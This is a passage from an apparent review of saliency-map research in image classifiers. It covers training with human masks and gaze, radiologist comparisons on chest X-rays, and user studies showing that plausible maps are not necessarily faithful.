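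### Better maps and better generalisation

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) initially expected networks with more expert-like maps to generalise better. They compared several ways of training ResNet-18 networks with masks that marked the relevant part of each image. One was the penalty of Ross and colleagues. Another, GradMask, takes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores and penalises it outside the mask. ActDiff, a method of their own, feeds the network both the original image and a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises differences between the internal features for the two. As a control, they trained networks only on the shuffled copies.

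In an artificial task, the networks had to distinguish images with one cross from images with two. During training, a box in one bottom corner indicated the class, and in the test images the box was in the opposite corner. An ordinary network relied on the box and ranked every test pair the wrong way round, giving an AUC of 0. The AUC is the chance that an image of one class gets a higher score than an image of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The two gradient penalties stopped the networks from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance. Across the runs, better maps were associated with better generalisation.

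The exception was the control, in which networks trained on the shuffled copies generalised well but their maps still highlighted the box. The box was absent from their training data, so they could not have learned either to use it as a clue or to ignore it.

Viviano and colleagues then built two tasks from medical images in which a disease was correlated with the hospital or the angle of the image, and changed that correlation in the test images. Training with masks helped the networks cope with the change. But how well a network generalised was not strongly related to how much its map overlapped the expert's mask. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. For example, a scanner that brightens the whole image also brightens the lungs, so a network could identify the hospital using only the regions a doctor would examine.

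Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this idea with planted shortcuts. They put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and linked the type of clothing to a coloured square in the corner, the kind of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. They trained some networks with penalties that used masks of the clothing to push the gradient onto it. For others, they used the same masks to alter the training images, and the most successful alteration was to add versions that showed only the clothing. The table gives the largest average improvements, in percentage points.

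| Use of the masks | Map on the clothing | Accuracy with the shortcut randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Constrain the gradient map | +14 | +1.6 |
| Alter the training images | Not the main effect | +4.8 |

Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the randomised test, so the gain of 1.6 points is a best case. They also ran the networks on images with only the clothing or only the shortcut. Subtracting the second accuracy from the first shows, without a map, which evidence a network can use. Training on altered images shifted this balance towards the clothing. This training worked less well for the colour cast, because cutting out the background leaves the cast on the clothing. The gradient penalties were more competitive there.

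Results from other tasks are similar. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) studied text classifiers trained to highlight the words that people consider important. Better agreement with people did not predict better performance on new kinds of text, and forcing the classifiers to rely more on those words made performance worse.

When training with human maps improves performance, the maps may not be the reason. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) examined HINT, which makes a question-answering network more sensitive to the image regions that people marked. On a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test, HINT raised test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%. Random importance scores gave similar results, even when the researchers drew new scores for every pass through the data. Accuracy on the training questions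 fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with the human maps, so the benefit may come from fitting the training answers less closely.

### Training guided by eye movements

Changing the images instead of the loss avoids rewarding a network for its map. van Dyck, Denzler and Gruber (2022), in *Guiding visual attention in deep convolutional neural networks*, recorded people's gaze on photographs from 12 categories and blurred the parts that attracted few fixations. They retrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on the blurred photographs. A control network got the reverse treatment, with blur where people had looked. On new photographs, the researchers compared Grad-CAM maps with gaze:

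| Training images | Accuracy | Median similarity to gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Unblurred | 88.27% | 0.24 |
| Blurred where people did not look | 82.22% | 0.23 |
| Blurred where people looked | 81.11% | 0.10 |

Training on images with only the fixated parts sharp did not make the network's maps more human-like, but blurring those parts instead made the maps less human-like, especially for pictures with faces. The control network, trained with the fixated parts blurred, also lost slightly more accuracy, even though blur covered only 24% of the area of its images, compared with 76% in the other set, so the fixated parts evidently hold a lot of useful information.

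The failure to increase similarity is weak evidence, because the retraining barely changed the layer the maps came from. Van Dyck and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their manipulation may have only superficial effects.

In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained the attention weights of a ViT to bring its attention rollout closer to gaze maps from SALICON, while another term in the loss kept the network's final internal representation close to the original. A control network was trained the same way, but with the gaze maps shuffled between images. The network trained on the correct maps agreed better with people than both the control and the original did on all five measures. The table shows how much more attention each gave to people and animals than to other objects, and to small objects than to large ones.

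| Preference | Original | Shuffled maps | Correct maps | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and animals | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Small objects | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 | 0.030 |

The shuffled maps produced half of the first shift and about two-fifths of the second. They cannot contain information about a particular picture, but they share the centre bias of human gaze. Without this control, both shifts would have seemed to come entirely from learning where people look in each picture.

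Knights argues that the reversed preference for small objects reflects a real change in how the network represents images, because the loss had no term for object size. But the gaze maps already contain that preference, so a network that learns to copy them will acquire it. Classification accuracy stayed the same on ordinary, distorted and unfamiliar images. Knights presents this as a benefit, and it is one for anyone who wants a more human-like map without losing accuracy. It also means that moving the map towards human gaze did not measurably improve classification.

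The same approach failed on a ResNet-50, lowering the correlation between its Grad-CAM maps and gaze from 0.39 to 0.11 and its accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights attributes this to convolutional networks having no separate attention weights to adjust. That cannot be a general obstacle, because the harmonizer improved both agreement and accuracy in a ResNet-50. The training term reduced the correlation it was meant to increase, which suggests a problem with the optimisation.

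### Object masks and controls with the same information

Some recent methods use object masks, which are easier to obtain than importance maps. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to make its average Grad-CAM value high inside the mask and low outside it. To save time, it adds up the class scores of all the images in a batch and runs one backward pass. Each image affects only its own score, so the derivatives are the same as with separate passes.

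On pet photographs, a ResNet-18's maps overlapped the masks by 67.1%, compared with 2.5% for a method that takes its target regions from another AI model. The large difference mostly shows that the training achieved its target. Hundal and colleagues also report that the highlighted regions had over 35% more influence on the network's decisions than with recent methods. This result is more relevant because it concerns the network's output.

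A method that uses masks also needs a control that gets the same masks without a loss on the map. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) included two such controls, which used the masks only to remove or replace backgrounds in the training images. The paper's own method searches for a few image regions that preserve the prediction when shown alone and weaken it when removed, then penalises the contribution of regions outside the mask. The table gives accuracy in percent on ordinary validation images.

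| Network and dataset | No masks | Background removed | Background replaced | Map penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Saliency-Bench | 61.61 | 64.35 | 64.78 | 65.43 |
| ViT, Saliency-Bench | 53.82 | 57.45 | 58.76 | 58.06 |
| ResNet-101, Saliency-Bench | 41.16 | 56.29 | 55.91 | 55.90 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-S | 79.05 | 80.05 | 80.62 | 79.84 |
| ViT, ImageNet-S | 79.05 | 76.94 | 74.89 | 79.44 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-S | 70.30 | 70.76 | 69.13 | 73.14 |

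On Saliency-Bench, most of the improvement came from having the masks. The ResNet-101 gained almost 15 points with the map penalty, but it gained just as much with altered backgrounds. On ImageNet-S, the map penalty beat both controls for the ViT, mainly because the controls did worse than training without masks. The clearest evidence for the penalty itself is the ResNet-101's gain of 2.8 points on ImageNet-S, which neither control matched.

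### Evidence after a map has been a target

When a ViT has been trained with the harmonizer, a high correlation between its gradient map and a ClickMe map shows that the training worked and carried over to new images, whereas in an ordinary ViT it would be a discovery about the network. A harmonized network is therefore not evidence that accurate networks come to see like people, and its agreement score should not be ranked with those of ordinary networks.

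Attribution methods that were not used in training provide a somewhat more independent check. Chen and colleagues tested their networks with two kinds, RISE and gradient-based maps. For the ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, the share of images in which the map landed on the object rose from 40.33% to 46.00% with RISE and from 37.90% to 48.91% with Grad-CAM. These gains make it less likely that the network had merely learned to produce better maps under one method. They still caution that overlap with a mask does not prove that the network relies on the object.

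To test that, researchers have to change the evidence in the images and measure how the network's decisions change. The harmonized ViT would be a good subject. If it relies less on context than an ordinary ViT trained with the same recipe, as its maps suggest, putting a dog on an unusual background should mislead it less often. Comparing it with two more copies, one trained on shuffled ClickMe maps and one on a smooth blob in the middle of every image, would show how much of any improvement depends on what people marked.

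## Studies with radiologists and with people reading the maps

In medicine, the human map is usually an expert's outline of a finding, such as a tumour or a collapsed lung. Makers of X-ray software already show doctors a network's map alongside the image, partly to help them decide whether to believe the network's diagnosis. How useful this is depends on whether the map agrees with an expert's outline, and on what the doctor concludes from the map.

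### Radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays

Researchers at Stanford University compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They trained three kinds of convolutional network to detect ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes. They tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on all three networks. They tested layer-wise relevance propagation, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT and occlusion (which covers parts of the image in turn) on only one of them, DenseNet121.

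Two radiologists outlined the findings in a test set of 668 X-rays as the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how closely experts' outlines match. The researchers could therefore judge the network's maps against the agreement experts achieve rather than against perfect agreement.

They turned each map into a mask $A$ by applying a threshold, and measured its overlap with the reference outline $B$ by intersection over union:

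$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union is the area that both the map and the reference outline cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The hit rate, a more lenient measure, is how often the map's highest point falls inside the reference outline. For comparison, the second group of radiologists also marked the most representative point of each finding.

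Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best, but its overlap was on average 24.0% lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hit rate. The network detected medical devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the peak of its map fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases. The radiologists' hit rate for devices was above 90%.

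Grad-CAM had significantly higher overlap than the radiologists for two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). For consolidation, its overlap was more than twice as high. Since overlap cannot exceed 1, the radiologists' overlap must have been below 0.44, so the difference probably reflects how little experts agree on the borders of consolidation. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

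Overlap was worst for small, elongated and irregular findings. The researchers suspect that the coarseness of Grad-CAM is the cause. Software stretches its grid of 14 by 14 values over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers about 143 pixels in each direction. An error of one cell lowers the overlap much more for a small finding than for a large one. Suppose a map is centred on a square finding but extends one cell too far on every side. The overlap is 1000²/1286², or 0.60, if the finding is 1,000 pixels wide, but 100²/386², or 0.07, if it is 100 pixels wide. The researchers tested size and shape separately, so we cannot tell from their analysis how much irregular shape matters by itself.

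They also found that overlap rose with the network's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.29 across all findings. Part of this correlation results from the method, because they emptied the mask whenever the predicted probability was below a threshold. Hit rates, which they calculated without this step, rose with confidence for only four of the ten findings.

### Average outlines, random weights and retrained networks

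Many findings tend to occur in the same part of the chest, so a map can overlap an outline without reflecting anything about the patient. Arun, Gaw and colleagues measured this in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) by averaging the outlines from their training and validation images into a single mask and scoring it against every test image. They also trained networks on experts' outlines or boxes to see how well a network can locate a finding when that is its task.

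Their score treats each pixel's importance as a prediction of whether the pixel lies inside the outline. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outlined area that the map marks. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, and higher is better. The table compares this score for maps from Inception v3.

| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
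|---|---|---|
| Network trained on outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best of eight attribution methods | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline or box, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI, which divides the picture into regions and ranks them by the integrated gradients inside them, agreed best with the experts and was the only method that significantly beat the average mask. But it failed the randomisation check on both datasets and was among the methods least sensitive to what the network had learned, probably because its regions come from the picture rather than the network. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad maps agreed better with the experts' boxes with random weights than with trained ones.

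The other results of the check are harder to interpret. Guided backpropagation passed on both datasets and the plain gradient failed on the collapsed-lung dataset, roughly the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues found. A method passed if randomizing the network's weights changed its maps more than they normally differ between two patients, as measured by structural similarity. Plain gradient maps are so speckled that two patients' maps may already have little in common, which would make that threshold hard to reach.

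Arun and colleagues also trained Inception v3 twice on the same data and compared the maps from the two versions. For collapsed lungs, the structural similarity was 0.18 with SmoothGrad and 0.64 with XRAI, compared with 0.98 for two networks trained on the outlines. This comparison is somewhat unfair to attribution methods, because the networks trained on outlines had the same target and should produce similar results. Two classifiers can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. Low repeatability is still a practical problem for a doctor, who may see a different explanation for the same diagnosis after a routine software update.

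They advise using a network trained to locate findings if the doctor needs the location. That is sound, but such a network doesn't explain a separate classifier's predictions. For example, it can show where the lung has collapsed but not why the classifier predicted a collapse.

### Two readings of poor overlap

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a tube on an X-ray suggests that the lung has collapsed. Much of the tube may lie outside the radiologist's outline. If a network relies on the tube, a faithful map will highlight it and score badly for overlap. The score can also be low because the network relies on the collapsed lung but the map marks the wrong place. Arun and colleagues list the tube among their study's limitations, and the Stanford researchers say they cannot tell whether the network or the attribution method is at fault.

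Changing the image can help distinguish the two cases. If painting out the tube lowers the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.2 and painting out the collapsed area hardly changes it, the map correctly highlighted the tube, and the classifier needs fixing. The reverse result would count against the map. Both tests have the usual problem that the altered X-ray may be unlike anything in the training data.

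Other medical studies leave the same ambiguity. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional ResNet. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none accurately marked its core. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* studied glaucoma and found that most maps emphasised the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, as medical criteria do. This held only for diseased eyes in the researchers' own dataset. On images from elsewhere, the networks were less accurate and the maps no longer matched the criteria. The networks may have relied on different evidence in the new images, but saturated gradients could also have distorted the maps.

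### Recognising a picture from one twentieth of it

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues in Dresden tested what people and a network can do with the areas highlighted in a map. They reused the 60 scene photographs from the group's earlier comparison of gaze, drawings and Grad-CAM, and blacked out everything except the 5% of each picture with the highest values in a map. The maps came from people's deliberate gaze or drawings, Grad-CAM, or XRAI.

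In each trial, people saw a category name for one second, then a fragment, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. In the harder of two experiments, the wrong names were always close alternatives, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The table shows the errors of the 24 participants in that experiment. The last column shows how often ResNet-152, the network that Grad-CAM and XRAI were used to explain, had the right category among its top five when given the object fragments.

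| Fragment chosen by | Errors, objects | Errors, indoor scenes | Errors, landscapes | Network correct, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% |
| Drawings | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% |

The network recognised lighthouses and windmills far more often from the parts people had drawn than from the parts its own Grad-CAM maps had ranked highest. Grad-CAM tended to select the lower part of these buildings, and people also found those fragments hard to recognise. So for these pictures, at least some of the disagreement between Grad-CAM and people probably came from errors in the maps. However, there were only 20 object pictures, and mostly black images are unlike those the network was trained on. The gaze fragments showed much the same content as the drawings, but the network did badly with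 them, perhaps because they consisted of scattered blobs.

For indoor scenes, people made the most errors with XRAI fragments and, in a separate experiment, rated them lowest, at 4.5 out of 10. The network could not identify any indoor scene from 5% of the picture, but from about 25% upwards it did best with XRAI fragments. A map that seems poor to people can therefore select areas that are useful to the network.

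People can also misjudge which parts of a picture they need to recognise a scene. Zhang and colleagues had people rank segments of pictures by relevance. In a second part of the study, described by Müller and colleagues, a new group tried to recognise the scenes as segments appeared in order of relevance. This group needed fewer segments when the order came from a network's map than when it came from people's rankings, which had neglected the surroundings that help in recognising a scene. An expert's outline may likewise omit evidence that the expert uses without noticing.

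### Judging whether a network used the caption

People usually read a map to draw a conclusion about the network, such as whether it relies on the object or on something printed beside it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how well people do this. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption written at the bottom. For one network the caption always named the object, and for others a random word replaced it in some or all of the pictures. They then tested each network on pictures without captions, and if accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network had relied mainly on the picture.

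In one study, 50 people recruited online each saw maps from one network, made with either integrated gradients or SmoothGrad. After seeing four pictures of a class with their maps, participants rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, each on a ten-point scale. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one type of map led people to the right answer, the other did not.

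The correct answer was only approximately known. High accuracy without captions shows that the picture is enough, but a network might still use the caption when there is one, so some maps that highlighted the caption may have been accurate. That can't explain all the errors, because one of the networks was trained on entirely random captions, which carried no information about the picture. For cabs, people who saw that network's maps still judged the picture and the caption to be about equally important. Both kinds of map tend to emphasise sharp edges, which printed letters have, so the caption may stand out whether or not it matters.

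Kim and colleagues used the experiment to argue for their own method, which uses example images to test how sensitive a network is to a concept such as "striped". They also tested only two types of map and two networks. But the result is a serious problem for the common practice of showing someone a few heatmaps and asking what the network relies on.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

If people understand a classifier, they should be able to predict its answers. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports that Colin and colleagues (2022) tested this with three classifiers and found that Grad-CAM improved people's predictions for only one of them. Faithfulness scores did not indicate which maps would help. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) similarly found that how well a map located the object was a poor predictor of how well people could judge whether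 the classifier was right.

In their own experiment, Kares and colleagues divided 166 graduates in information technology into three groups. One group saw maps made with Grad-CAM, one with guided backpropagation and one with LIME, which hides parts of the picture and measures how the output changes. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with their maps and estimated how often a ResNet50 classified pictures of that class correctly. They then predicted which of six further pictures it would get right.

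| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Share of the map inside a box around the object | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Grad-CAM helped people estimate accuracy significantly better than LIME or guided backpropagation did. For single pictures, only its lead over LIME was significant. Guided backpropagation did best on four of the study's seven mathematical scores, including deletion and the share of the map inside the box. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups, so asking participants which maps they liked would not have shown which ones helped them.

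The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show that Grad-CAM was better than showing no map. The 37% error rate is also poor. A ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the pictures were typical, participants who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about 25% of the time.

Kares and colleagues also examined whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. They tested seven scores in each of the three groups and found 12 significant associations, seven of them in the opposite direction to what they expected. Better deletion scores went with better estimates in two groups, as did having more of the map inside the box. There were only 12 classes, so one or two unusual classes could produce such a pattern. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes,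 so it probably overstates how certain these associations are.

### Where maps have helped

Maps seem most useful for detecting a particular bias. Müller and colleagues report that in experiments by Colin and colleagues, maps helped people notice a classifier's biases and work out its visual strategy, but did not help them understand why it failed on difficult pictures. This fits the earlier work with planted cues, where maps were most useful to readers who already knew what to look for.

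Maps have helped little when people classify the images themselves. Chu and colleagues (2020) and Nguyen and colleagues found no improvement when people saw maps along with the full picture, and Chu and colleagues' participants did about as well whether the maps marked relevant or irrelevant areas. Müller and colleagues point out that people recognise most natural scenes at a glance, so a map adds little. A map may help more when the important area is hard to find, as with a small defect in an industrial part. It is unlikely to help when the difficulty is identifying the object, because it only shows people where to look.

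A map may not improve performance even when the task is to find a small abnormality on a medical image, where it should be useful. Arun and colleagues cite a study by Sayres and colleagues (2019) in which doctors graded diabetic eye disease with the help of a network. The doctors performed no better with the network's prediction and a map made with integrated gradients than with the prediction alone.

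### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A map is plausible if it highlights what a person would expect, and faithful if it reflects what drives the network's output. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how much the two can differ. They applied several attribution methods to a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. In their example of a malignant case, every map made for a specific class highlighted the lesion, so a doctor would have little reason to distrust any of them.

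The researchers' deletion and insertion tests showed clear differences between the methods. For these tests, they excluded patches from the transformer's computation instead of painting over them.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Grad-SAM (attention weighted by class gradients) | 0.412 | 0.525 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.637 |

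Grad-CAM did much better than Grad-SAM, although its map of the malignant case was more diffuse. When Poolpol and colleagues painted patches black instead, all the methods had deletion scores close to that of a random ranking, so the result depends on the test. The network was only moderately accurate, at 57%, and is not convolutional. But the example still shows that a map can highlight the lesion without being faithful.

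Doctors can't tell whether a map is faithful to the model by looking at it, so they are likely to judge it by how plausible it looks. In a survey that Arun and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly, even though it had failed the original randomisation check.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects the choice of method. Suppose a hospital tests 100 classifiers, of which 80 rely on the lesion and 20 on a marker that identifies the scanner. Method A highlights the lesion for 90% of the classifiers, whatever they rely on. Method B highlights it for 90% of the classifiers that rely on the lesion but only 10% of those that rely on the marker. Doctors accept a classifier if its map highlights the lesion.

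| | Sound classifiers accepted | Faulty classifiers accepted | Faulty share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 72 | 18 | 20% |
| Method B | 72 | 2 | 2.7% |

With method A, the share of faulty classifiers is the same as before anyone looked at a map, so the maps provide no information. Yet method A's maps look right for 90 classifiers and method B's for only 74, so doctors who choose the method whose maps look right more often will choose A. They would be selecting a method because it agrees with their own idea of the evidence, then treating that agreement as a sign that the classifier is sound. To avoid this, researchers can include classifiers with known faults, as Kim and colleagues did with captions, and score readers on whether they find the faults rather than on whether they like the maps.
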